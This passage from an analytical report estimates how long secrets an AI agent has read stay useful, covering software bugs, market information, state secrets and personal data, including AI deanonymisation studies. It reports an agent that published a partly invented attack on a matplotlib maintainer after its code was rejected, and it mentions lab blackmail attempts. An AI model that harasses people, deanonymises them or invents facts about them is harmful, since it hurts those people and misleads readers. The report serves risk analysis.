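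- Some models may have seen Microsoft's fixes in training, which would fill the sample with bugs that had already ended. Leaving out the 27 findings where the dates make this possible raises the overall half-life from 7.7 to 8.8 months.
- Ten survivors are very few. Even if every finding were independent, the data would fit a half-life for serious bugs of anywhere from about 2.6 to 4.7 months.

The findings are not independent, because a bug that two models found counts twice. The 110 surviving findings were only 70 distinct bugs. Kim and colleagues don't give the matching number for the bugs that had stopped working, so readers can't correct the half-lives. If several models find the same easy bugs and Microsoft fixes those bugs early, the double counting makes the half-lives too short.

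Only 16 of the 70 distinct survivors were found by more than one model. The models often missed bugs in code they had examined. For 77 of the 110 surviving findings, another model had inspected the same function by the same stage of its search and never reported a bug in it. Any particular searcher therefore remains unlikely to rediscover a given bug, even with these tools. But Microsoft's updates, which draw on many searchers, removed most of the serious bugs within nine months.

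Vendors seem to fix the most dangerous bugs first, so the harm an agent could do with its collection of bugs should fall faster than the number still unfixed. But bugs that only disclose memory lasted more than twice as long as the serious ones, and they can help an attacker make another exploit work.

### Old bugs, bulk reports and the time to fix

Lbath and colleagues looked for similar changes across all software in the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities. The register gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Between July and October 2026, serious bugs that were at least ten years old were disclosed at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. This comparison covers only bugs whose age is known, which are most of those in the Linux kernel but just 2 to 3% of those in other software.

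That weakens the argument that a bug which has stayed secret for ten years will probably last another ten. The argument works when each bug's chance of being found in a given year stays roughly the same. If better tools raise that chance for every bug at once, past survival is a much weaker guide to the future. The number of undiscovered old bugs can't have changed much in a year, so the chance that someone reports a given one has presumably risen by about the same factor of 6 to 11. Dividing the 4.8-year half-life from BUSBY's collection by 6 gives about ten months, and by 11 about five. This is only a rough check, because it mixes two very different groups of bugs, but the result is close to the Windows figures.

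A report doesn't guarantee a fix. The Zero Day Initiative's medians of about 100 days include only bugs that vendors fixed, so they can hold steady even as more reports go unanswered. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5% (165) of the 3,216 bugs that Anthropic had sent them directly, and 25% of another 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first. Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer reports, had 82 of 87 fixed. Some of the bulk reports are recent and may yet lead to fixes. But low fix rates predate AI bug reports. From 2019 to 2023, Linux developers fixed only 26% of the bugs from an automated testing system within 90 days.

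A bug can stay useful to someone who knows about it long after the software's maintainer learns of it, especially if the maintainer is a volunteer with hundreds of other reports to read. An operator shouldn't assume a bug will be fixed within 90 days of being reported unless the vendor has a record of meeting such deadlines.

### Whether attacks are getting faster

Published measures disagree on whether attackers are exploiting vulnerabilities sooner. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. Among bugs added within 90 days of becoming public, the median time from publication to being added was two to five days in every year since 2022, with no trend. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, also found no change in the share of bugs that attackers had used by the day of disclosure. But Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm,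 reported that the mean time from fix to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came a week before the fix on average.

A negative figure means that the average first attack came before the fix. This mean can differ widely from the median. If attackers first use nine bugs two days after the fix and a tenth 90 days before it, the median is two days after the fix and the mean is about seven days before it. A few long-running secret attacks, or a larger share of them among the cases a firm investigates, can therefore lower Mandiant's figure without any change in the typical case. The starting points also differ, since Mandiant counts from the fix and Lbath and colleagues count from the public record. Most of the drop in Mandiant's figure came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

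These figures show that once a bug is public, a company may have only days before strangers try to exploit it. They don't show how long a secret bug stays useful, because they cover only bugs that attackers are known to have used, and they count only up to the first attack anyone noticed. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that attacks with secret bugs went on for an average of 312 days before the bug became public.

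### When a hint is enough to find a bug again

An operator may delete a bug report but leave the agent with a vague note of which file the bug is in. Two experiments show how much such a hint helps. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 vulnerabilities that a more elaborate AI system had already found in eight projects. The models knew which files to examine (usually one, never more than seven) but not what was wrong with them. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and the ten together found 85. The task was much easier in web languages than in C, where the typical model found 31%.

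David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, got a much lower rate with harder targets. They chose six bugs in operating systems and video software, all linked to Claude Mythos Preview's published discoveries, and gave three other models the file containing each bug. The models found the intended bug in only 6 of 54 attempts, and GPT-5.5 accounted for five of those six. They usually settled early on other suspicious code in the same file.

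Neither experiment tested a rumour, which might describe the kind of bug without naming the file. A file name is enough to find many ordinary bugs cheaply, especially with repeated attempts, but it is often not enough to find subtle ones. Linux's maintainers go further and now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public, because they assume others can find it the same way.

A case from the autumn of 2026 gives their view some support. About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. Its maintainers had known since 2024 of a weakness in how it handles running out of memory, but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a good fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's tools, found an exploitable flaw on 11 August 2026.

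Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported the same flaw within six weeks. Other accounts differ. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's researchers found it on the same day as Calif and that Wiz, a Google-owned security firm, later found an additional flaw. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, says that OpenAI and Wiz found the flaws later and independently. Calif and OpenAI were partners in the same programme, so Wiz is the clearest case of rediscovery. Even so, at least two groups found closely related flaws within weeks, in code that had been vulnerable for a decade.

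The secret didn't quite last until the fix. On 20 October an anonymous user of the forum Hacker News posted some information about the flaws. Early the next morning, about 12 hours before the planned release, Amazon's decoy servers recorded several different exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The timing suggests a partial leak was enough for some attackers. But Amazon had seen an attempt on 17 October, before the leak, so at least one attacker had another source. It is unclear whether the early exploits would have worked on real websites.

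Calif's knowledge was exclusive for at most a few weeks and usable everywhere for 71 days, from 11 August until the fix on 21 October. But for anyone who had read the maintainers' discussions in 2024, the information was of little use at first and became dangerous two years later, when better tools arrived. A survival curve can't show that increase, because it never rises. An operator shouldn't assume a bug is harmless just because nobody can exploit it yet.

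### How long to assume a bug stays useful

Evidence from 2026 supports a half-life of about three to eight months for a secret bug in widely used software whose vendor is actively searching for bugs. At the short end, which fits the serious Windows bugs, the chance that the bug still works falls to 10% after about 11 months. At the long end, this takes a little over two years. For a program that few people examine, BUSBY's half-life of 4.8 years is the safer assumption, which means the chance takes 16 years to fall to 10%. Nobody has measured how long bugs last in neglected software since AI tools became common, and a bug's type does not reliably predict how long it will last.

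An operator that knows what the agent read doesn't have to wait for someone else to find the bug. It can report the bug to the vendor, if nobody has, and ask when to expect a fix, which usually takes a responsive vendor about four months. In the meantime, it can switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the program. Someone who knows about the bug may still use it before the fix arrives, but with a release date the operator at least knows which months are dangerous.

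On the operator's own systems, a bug stays useful until the fix reaches the last machine the agent could get to, because an attacker needs only one. If each of 50 machines independently has a 5% chance of lacking the fix, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. A company that reports 95% of its machines patched has therefore hardly shortened the bug's shelf life. Companies often fall well short of 95%. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the vulnerabilities attackers were known to be using in 2025. In the residual-leverage sum, S for a bug should be the chance that at least one reachable machine is still vulnerable.

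Some machines will never get the fix. PHP's official update covered only version 8.2 and later, which left out more than a third of PHP websites, according to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 73% of installations running versions without active support. Volunteers and distributors have released fixes for some older versions, but a security specialist quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* said the unmaintained servers "will be targets for a long time".

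On a machine like that, S stays at 1. Deleting the agent's notes doesn't help, because the agent or anyone else can look up the bug once it has been published. The operator has to replace the program or cut off every route the agent could use to reach it.

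## Plans, market information and state secrets, which events overtake

A plan loses most of its value to an outsider once the planned event takes place. On 15 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent the timetable for air strikes in Yemen to a group chat. A colleague had added the editor of The Atlantic magazine to the chat by mistake. The message arrived about half an hour before the first jets were due to take off, and anyone who wanted to warn the targets had about two hours before the first strikes were due. The Atlantic published the timetable eleven days later, too late to warn the targets.

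### Secrets that end on a date

If the date of the event is fixed, the survival curve stays at 1 until the event and then drops almost to zero. But dates slip, so an operator usually has to allow for several possible dates. Suppose a company expects to announce a merger in 60 days, with a 70% chance of keeping to that date, a 20% chance of announcing 30 days late and a 10% chance of taking even longer. Ignoring leaks, the chance that the plan is still secret is 100% on day 59, 30% on day 61 and 10% on day 91. An exponential curve with a 60-day half-life would give 51%, 49% and 35%. On day 59, an operator relying on that curve would think the plan had about a 50% chance of being useless, when it was still fully usable.

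Some plans end without a public event. If merger talks fail in private, anyone who read the plan still knows that the board was willing to sell and at what price. Another bidder could use that information until the board changes its mind.

### How trading uses up information

Information about a company's value can also become useless before the announcement, because trading on it moves the price. If a share costs $50 and the merger will make it worth $60, every purchase by someone who knows this pushes the price up a little. Once the price reaches $60, they can no longer profit by buying.

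*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models how fast this happens when only one person has the information. The insider knows what a share will be worth at the end of the trading day. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, but they see only the total of everyone's orders, so they can't tell whether a large total comes from the insider or from the noise traders.

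Let v be the true value, p₀ the price before trading and x the number of shares the insider buys. Market makers raise the price by λ for each share of net demand, so the insider expects to pay p₀ + λx per share and to make a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx)·x

If there is only one round of trading, the insider's expected profit is largest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ, which puts the expected price halfway between p₀ and v. In the example, the insider buys just enough to push the price to $55 on average, because a larger order would raise the price of every share, and that would cost more than the extra shares would earn. In equilibrium λ = √Σ₀/2σ, where Σ₀ is the variance of the share's value as the market makers see it and σ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders. The more random trading there is, the less each order moves the price and the more the insider can earn.

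When trading is continuous, the insider spreads the purchases over the whole day, and the market makers' remaining uncertainty falls in a straight line:

Σ(t) = (1 − t)·Σ₀

Here t runs from 0 at the opening to 1 at the close, and the "day" can stand for any period that ends on a known date. The insider's expected remaining profit falls in the same way, so a quarter of the original profit remains when a quarter of the time is left. This decline is slower than exponential decay at first and faster at the end, and no profit remains at the close.

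The steady pace depends on λ, the amount an order moves the price, staying constant. If λ were going to fall later in the day, the insider could drive the price up now, sell at a good price later and make unlimited profits. If λ were going to rise, the insider would trade on all their information at once. Kyle shows that neither is possible in equilibrium.

Prices absorb private information much faster when insiders compete. In *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) model several insiders who have the same information. An insider who trades slowly risks losing the profit to a rival, so they all trade aggressively and most of the information reaches the price very quickly. As the time between trading rounds shrinks towards zero, all of it reaches the price immediately.

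How long a merger plan stays useful to an AI agent that has read it but isn't trading depends on how many other people know about it and are willing to trade. If nobody else trades on the plan, the price doesn't move and the plan keeps its full value until the announcement. If several hedge funds have heard about it, most of the value may be gone within minutes of their first orders. The agent's operator rarely knows whether others are trading on the plan. A rising share price is weak evidence that others know, since prices also rise for unrelated reasons.

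There are also theoretical reasons not to count on the market absorbing information early. Laffont and Maskin found that a large trader will often prefer to trade in a way that keeps the price from revealing the information, if the asset's return doesn't vary too much. In Kyle's model everyone knows when the value will become public, whereas in *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* the announcement comes at an unpredictable time and the insider keeps an advantage until then. An operator should therefore treat market information as useful until the announcement, even though it may lose value sooner.

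*Kyle Meets Friedman* drops another of Kyle's assumptions, that the insider receives information only once. Executives and hedge funds usually receive it over time, and so does an agent with standing access to a company's files. Revoking that access stops the agent from getting new information, and what it already has becomes less useful as the next announcement approaches. For a listed company's financial results, that announcement is usually no more than a few months away.

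### What publication does to a trading signal

Some market information, including trading signals, has no announcement date. A trading signal is a measurable feature of companies, such as recent share performance, that has helped predict which shares will do well. An investment firm's own signals are among its most valuable secrets, and they can keep working for years.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 signals that academics had published as predictors of stock returns. Portfolios built on the signals earned on average 26% less between the end of the original data and publication than they had in that data, and 58% less after publication. A signal that earned 1% a month in the original data would therefore earn 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

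The first drop may come partly from luck, because researchers who test many signals will find some that worked only by chance in the data they used. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the upper limit of this effect. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Publication therefore removed about 43% of the return a signal had been earning just before it (0.32 out of 0.74).

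More than half of the pre-publication return remained once anyone could read the paper. Returns fell furthest for the signals that had originally earned the most, presumably because those signals attracted the most money. Returns were higher where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which would discourage investors from competing the returns away. If a revoked agent has read a firm's private signal, the firm can't assume that a leak or publication would make the signal useless. McLean and Pontiff's data predate AI models that can read a new paper and build a trading strategy from it the same day, so returns may decline faster now.

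### Terms for people who leave with secrets

Employers have the same problem when a person leaves. On garden leave, an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll but may not work, see the company's files or start a new job. The employer has revoked the employee's access and keeps paying them while what they know goes out of date. Three to six months is common in British finance, and senior staff may serve a year. Massachusetts limits most noncompete agreements to 12 months after the job ends, but allows up to two years if the employee unlawfully took the employer's property.

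US securities rules impose a cooling-off period on company directors and officers who set up plans to trade their shares automatically, to keep them from trading on inside information. Since 2023, they have had to wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and up to 120 if the company has not yet published its results for the quarter. By then, most of what they knew when they set up the plan should be public or out of date. The cooling-off period for senior US officials bars them from lobbying their former department for one year, or two for the most senior, which restricts the use of their contacts more than of their knowledge.

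A court has to work out from evidence how long a ban should last. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), a dispute between two makers of frozen potatoes over a blade for cutting curly fries, a US appeals court upheld an eight-month ban on McCain selling fries made with the blade. The ban was meant to remove the head start McCain had gained from Lamb-Weston's secrets. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a ban can continue for a while after the secret becomes public, because a company that started early is still ahead of rivals who have just learned the method.

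These terms are estimates of how long information stays useful, made by people who stand to lose if they are wrong. A bank that pays a trader to stay at home for six months expects the trader's knowledge to be worth more than six months' salary to a competitor, but doesn't think a seventh month is worth paying for.

The estimates are rough, however, because garden leave also gives the bank time to win over the trader's clients, and its length depends on what the trader will accept and what a court will enforce. Garden leave also works partly because people forget. After six months away, a trader remembers the general strategy but probably not the size of each position, while an agent's stored notes are as exact as when it wrote them. An operator can start from the human terms for information that events make obsolete, such as prices and positions, but those terms are too short for information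 that loses value mainly because people forget it.

### How long US state secrets officially last

Governments make such estimates on a much larger scale. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets the rules for classifying US national security information. An official who classifies something must choose a date or event for its release, based on how long the information will remain sensitive. The order then adds a series of deadlines:

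| Deadline | Applies to | What can stay classified longer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Information for which the official can't name an earlier date or event | Information the official judges sensitive for up to 25 years |
| 25 years | Records of permanent historical value | Nine categories, including active war plans, usable intelligence methods and current vulnerabilities |
| 50 years | Records exempted at 25 years | Identities of human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and other information in "extraordinary cases" |
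| 75 years | Records exempted at 50 years | Specific information that an interagency panel agrees to exempt |

The last three deadlines fall on 31 December, and the order releases the records automatically, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Human sources and key weapons concepts are also the only kinds of information that an official may first classify without setting a release date within the 25-year limit. Information about nuclear weapons falls largely under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act.

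The order was still in force in September 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* urged Congress to write its own classification rules. In 2025, President Trump had ordered the release of particular collections, including the files on Martin Luther King's assassination, without changing the general deadlines. An October 2026 Pentagon memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, starts a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents but does not change the deadlines.

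The deadlines are a poor measure of how long information stays useful. Officials have little reason to choose a short period, since an early release could embarrass them and a late one seldom does. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) cites a congressman's statement that estimates of how much classified material is wrongly labelled range from 50% to 90%. The end dates are also unreliable. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, releases can stall for decades because the National Archives has to send records back to every agency with an interest in them. Under the order, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. A document can therefore stay classified after newspapers have published it, or for another 20 years after it stops being useful to an adversary.

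The order is more useful for ranking kinds of secrets by how long they stay sensitive. Officials with long experience of secrets expect most of them to lose their sensitivity within 10 to 25 years. They make their longest exceptions for people's identities and weapons designs, whose sensitivity doesn't depend on any event.

### Whether state secrets leak sooner

The order's deadlines are based on the assumption that the government can keep a secret for decades. Swire, a law professor who served on the group that reviewed US surveillance for President Obama, argued in 2015 that this was ceasing to be true for many intelligence activities. He expected, for three reasons, that important secrets would often come out within months or a few years.

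Computing has made leaks easier to publish and clues easier to combine. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg needed a newspaper to print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the newspaper's lawyers advised against it. A leaker can now post files online. Amateur astronomers around the world can track spy satellites by pooling their sightings.

The people who keep the secrets have changed too. Agencies rely more on contractors who move between employers, and on technical staff whose views differ from those of career officials. Edward Snowden, who exposed US surveillance programmes in 2013, was a contractor. None of the intelligence officials Swire spoke to considered him a whistleblower, but a leader at a large technology company thought more than 90% of the staff there would.

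Swire's remaining reason is a change in how agencies gather intelligence. Cold War listening posts picked up foreign signals from a distance, and the target had no way to notice. Agencies now break into phones and networks that ordinary citizens also use, so targets have a chance to detect the intrusion and insiders have a motive to object. Agencies also depend on many more companies, some of them tiny. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

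Several later leaks fit the argument. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools, some of them about a year old. Martin, in a HuffPost commentary, said that year's leaks confirmed Swire's view. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of classified material in an online chat group, and some of the papers were only weeks old when newspapers found them. Teixeira seems to have wanted to impress friends, a motive Swire doesn't list, but the ease of posting files is one of the causes Swire gives. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* adds that biometric passports and the lack of a believable online history make false identities harder to maintain.

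Many old secrets have still stayed secret. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), from the blog of the Public Interest Declassification Board, lists interviews by the commission on the September 11 attacks that the government hasn't released, including those with former CIA director George Tenet and former national security adviser Condoleezza Rice. In August 2026 a US appeals court let the National Security Agency keep withholding a report on the USS Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces attacked in 1967 (Bublé, 2026, *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*). Some records on King's assassination remain redacted despite the president's order, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

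Official release has slowed as well. The backlog of requests under the Freedom of Information Act grew from 115,080 in the 2016 financial year to 339,671 in 2025, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *It's time for Congress to reform FOIA*. Swire was writing about leaks, so this doesn't contradict him, and slower release could even encourage more leaks.

Famous leaks are also weak evidence in Swire's favour, because nobody can count the secrets that haven't leaked. Ablon and Bogart's collection of bugs included those that were still secret, but no outsider has a similar list of state secrets. The government has not published a count of its classification decisions since 2017, when officials made about 49 million decisions to classify new material that drew on existing secrets.

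If half of one year's classified material leaked within 25 years at a constant hazard, about 2.7% would leak each year. In the first year that would be about 1.3 million items, thousands of times more than the few hundred pages in the Teixeira leak. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since many of the 49 million decisions cover emails and reports that repeat the same facts, and one leaked page can expose a fact recorded in thousands of others. Foreign spies may also have stolen a great deal that nobody has published. Even so, the typical classified document clearly doesn't leak to the public within a few years.

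Swire's argument is more convincing for the secrets he had in mind, large surveillance programmes that thousands of people know about and many would object to. Such secrets probably do come out sooner than they did in the Cold War, though he offers causes and examples rather than a measured half-life. The argument doesn't give an operator reason to assume a shorter life for an ordinary confidential document. Few people know or care about such a document, and it may stay secret until someone deliberately releases it.

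### What remains useful after the event

A plan usually contains information that stays useful after the plan has been carried out. Anyone who read the Yemen timetable could learn the order in which the aircraft took off and how much time the planners left between waves of strikes. By the next day it was too late for the targets to use this against those strikes, but they could use it to prepare for the next ones.

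Executive Order 13526 treats this information separately from the plan. After 25 years, an agency can keep a war plan classified if the plan is still in effect, and it can withhold parts of an abandoned plan that reappear in an active one. It can keep an intelligence method classified if the method is in use, under development or "available for use", so a technique last used decades ago can stay secret as long as the agency might want it again. In each case the information stops being secret when the practice ends, and a single operation does not end the practice.

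Old business plans can also help someone predict new ones. Suppose an agent has read a company's plans for four acquisitions, all now complete. Each time, the company hired the same bank, began examining the target's accounts six weeks before the announcement, and offered about 30% more than the market price. If the agent later sees a calendar entry for the bank's visit to a supplier, it can guess the target, approximate date and price of a fifth acquisition. None of the old plans is useful alone, and the calendar entry would mean nothing to someone who hadn't read them.

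Under the order, officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none shows alone. A new document based on several classified sources takes the latest release date among them. Operators could apply both rules to an agent's notes. A summary of ten plans should stay secret for as long as anything in it remains useful, even if all ten events have passed.

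Knowledge of relationships can stay useful even longer. An agent that handled a merger may know which lender agrees to difficult terms, which director opposes the chief executive, and which official returns the company's calls. These facts stay useful as long as the people keep their positions and their opinions of one another. The two-year ban on officials lobbying their former departments reflects a similar judgement, since many of their old colleagues will have moved on by the time it ends.

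In the residual-leverage sum, the operator should therefore enter the plan and the habits behind it as separate items, because the plan's S drops on the day of the event, while the habits' S stays high until the company changes how it works, for example by using another bank or varying its timetable. Changing habits is slower and more expensive than rotating a key, and it works only if the company knows which habits the plans revealed.

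## Personal histories and encrypted records, which keep or gain value

An agent that has read a personnel file knows facts, such as employees' dates of birth, that nobody can change the way a company can change its bank or timetable. No event will make these facts obsolete, and some become more useful with time. Encrypted files can also gain value, because they are worthless to a holder without the key until someone finds a way to break the encryption.

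### What people can and can't replace

A bank can cancel a stolen card number within minutes, and the number would expire in a few years anyway. Home addresses last longer. About one American in ten moves in a given year, so if everyone were equally likely to move, half the addresses on a list would be out of date after about six and a half years. In practice, renters move far more often than homeowners, so the addresses still correct on an old list belong mostly to people who rarely move. A Social Security number, which Americans use to identify themselves to employers and banks, usually lasts for life because the government replaces it only in unusual cases, such as persistent identity theft, and a person's birth date, genome and medical history can't be replaced at all.

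In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal government's civilian workforce, disclosed two thefts of its records. One exposed the personnel files of 4.2 million people, and the other background investigations covering 21.5 million. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 3.6 million people were in both sets, for a total of 22.1 million people. Most had applied for security clearances, but ABA Journal's *Massive hack attack on feds compromised background-check info for 21.5M people* reports that 1.8 million had not, and were in the files because they were married to, lived with or were otherwise connected to an applicant.

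The stolen items differ in what would end their use to the thief:

| In the stolen files | Can the person replace it? | What would end its use |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords from application forms | Yes, in minutes | Changing the password |
| Home address | Only by moving | A move, although old addresses still help an impersonator |
| Social Security number | Rarely | A new number |
| Fingerprints | No | Death, or the end of fingerprint checks |
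| Names of relatives and acquaintances | No | Deaths and broken ties |
| Health, criminal and financial history | No | Death, or a change in what people consider shameful |

OPM (2015) at first said the intruders had taken the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, then raised the figure to 5.6 million. Police Magazine pointed out at the time that people can't change their fingerprints the way they can change a password or even a Social Security number.

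The government offered the victims three years of credit monitoring and identity-theft insurance, which Congress extended to ten. That cover was due to end on 30 September 2026. OPM decided against another extension because the programme was expensive and few people had claimed in recent years, according to Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026). The contracts were worth up to $756 million. A separate court settlement set aside $63 million for people who could show financial hardship from the breach, but only about 5,000 qualified, and they received $4.8 million in total.

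These figures suggest that the theft led to little ordinary fraud, but the files may still be useful. US officials attributed the theft to China, as Senator Mark Warner (2025) noted in a letter to OPM, and an intelligence service has little interest in opening credit cards. It could use the files to find out who has access to secrets, who is in debt and who has relatives abroad, and none of that would lead to an insurance claim. Warner and a colleague introduced a bill in August 2026 to give federal employees lifetime cover. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers spring to save ID theft services for OPM breach victims* described the bill as unlikely to pass because no Republican had sponsored it.

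The credit monitoring offered after a later breach was much shorter. Between October 2025 and July 2026, intruders read Pentagon personnel records on about three million people, 294,000 of them dead. The notice to one victim, whose Social Security number was exposed, offered 12 months of monitoring, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Database Breach Exposes Personal Information of More Than 3 Million* (2026). A thief can still use the number after the monitoring ends.

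### How old information becomes more useful

In the residual-leverage sum, v is the harm an agent could do with an item, and the examples so far have kept it fixed. For personal information, v can rise, most simply because the person it describes becomes prominent. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance per year of becoming a minister, a judge or a chief executive, and that revealing an embarrassing episode from their file would then do 50 times as much harm. After ten years, about 5% of the employees have become prominent, and the average harm per file is 3.4 times what it was, though it hasn't changed for the other 95%. The operator can't tell in advance which employees will become prominent, so it has to raise v for every file.

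Information also gains value when someone combines it with other data. A postcode, birth date and sex each reveal little, but an early study found that together they single out 87% of Americans. A medical record that includes these details but no name may therefore be anonymous only until someone finds a list that links them to a name. More such lists appear every year, so a file can stop being anonymous even if nobody changes it.

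The third cause is better tools. In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search histories of hundreds of thousands of users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified one woman by following up her searches, but doing the same for everyone would have taken far too much work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave some of the same histories to an AI agent with web access. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or unusual interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the team could confirm from public evidence, so those people's searches about their health, debts or family troubles may now be linked to their names. Because the team chose promising cases, this success rate can't be generalized to all AOL users.

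The same team measured the gain from better tools, using film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Each method had to find one user among 1,000 from a few of that user's ratings, with the dates and scores slightly wrong. Given two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 4.5 and 56 to 60% for the method that researchers had built for this purpose in the 2000s. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time. A better model therefore helps most when the holder has very little information to work with.

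The work has also become cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, removed the identifying details, and asked an agent to identify them. It correctly identified 226, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had made little effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

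### A test on 822 interviews

Researchers can rarely check how often such attacks succeed, because nobody knows for certain who wrote a truly anonymous text. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided this problem by producing anonymous texts about people they had already identified. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to a public page about their work. A language model turned facts from each page into an interview about using AI at work, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. People who tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones did no better than chance.

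Wen and Li told 15 configurations of AI models to identify the interviewees. Models with web access could run up to ten searches per interview, but the search tool hid all results from the original forum. The five best configurations named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews. Without search, three models still named the right person in 15 to 28%, using only what they had learned in training.

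The models' confidence ratings were also a good guide to which guesses were right. For the six strongest configurations with web access, 18 to 45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89 to 97% of those marked high confidence. Someone who wanted to threaten or expose the interviewees could use only the high-confidence names.

Common defences did not work well. Wen and Li masked the names of places and organisations in a sample of interviews where models had identified the person, and at least one model still did so in 85% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. An instruction to respect privacy worked best, cutting accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had come across it while searching, which an operator could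 not tell from the answers alone.

The 48% figure overstates how often most people could be identified, because Wen and Li wrote every interview from a public page that a search could find. When they tried to identify the speakers in 1,250 real interviews released by Anthropic, they could verify only 43 identifications, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since they had no list of names to check against. How easily someone can be identified depends heavily on how much about them is online, and that amount seldom shrinks.

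An operator who strips the names from an agent's notes should therefore assume that the agent can restore some of them, and that a later model could restore more. Blocking the agent's web access makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The agent may also identify people when its task doesn't call for it. In a controlled test by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 was given such a task and matched anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

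### An agent that used a person's history against him

In February 2026 an AI agent used Scott Shambaugh's record to attack him in public, as he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting program with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution and had set that task aside for beginners.

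A long post then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post went through his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, used personal information from elsewhere on the web, and presented some invented details as fact. A second post listed what the agent had learned, including that contributors' histories were useful for showing hypocrisy. The agent later published an apology.

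What happened is well established because the posts and the rejected code were public, but it isn't clear who decided to attack Shambaugh. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Its operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it beforehand, but nobody has verified this. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent.

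The attack didn't get the code accepted. Gizmodo found the post's argument fairly unconvincing, and Shambaugh at first called the attack ineffectual. But he later estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, which the site later admitted.

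The case matters here because an agent, or someone using one, found material in years of ordinary public work by a person with little to hide. The agent had no privileged access to revoke. It used no secrets and didn't threaten to publish anything, so this wasn't blackmail of the kind that models have attempted in laboratory experiments. If the agent had also read the person's personnel file, it would have had more material to choose from, and more of that material would have been true.

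### When personal information loses its force

Some personal information stops being dangerous when the person it concerns dies, but this takes longer than the other ways of losing value covered so far in this report. A 40-year-old American has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next year and roughly even odds of living past 80. Because the risk of death rises with age, the share of this information that is still dangerous stays high for decades and then falls quickly, the reverse of the pattern for leaked passwords.

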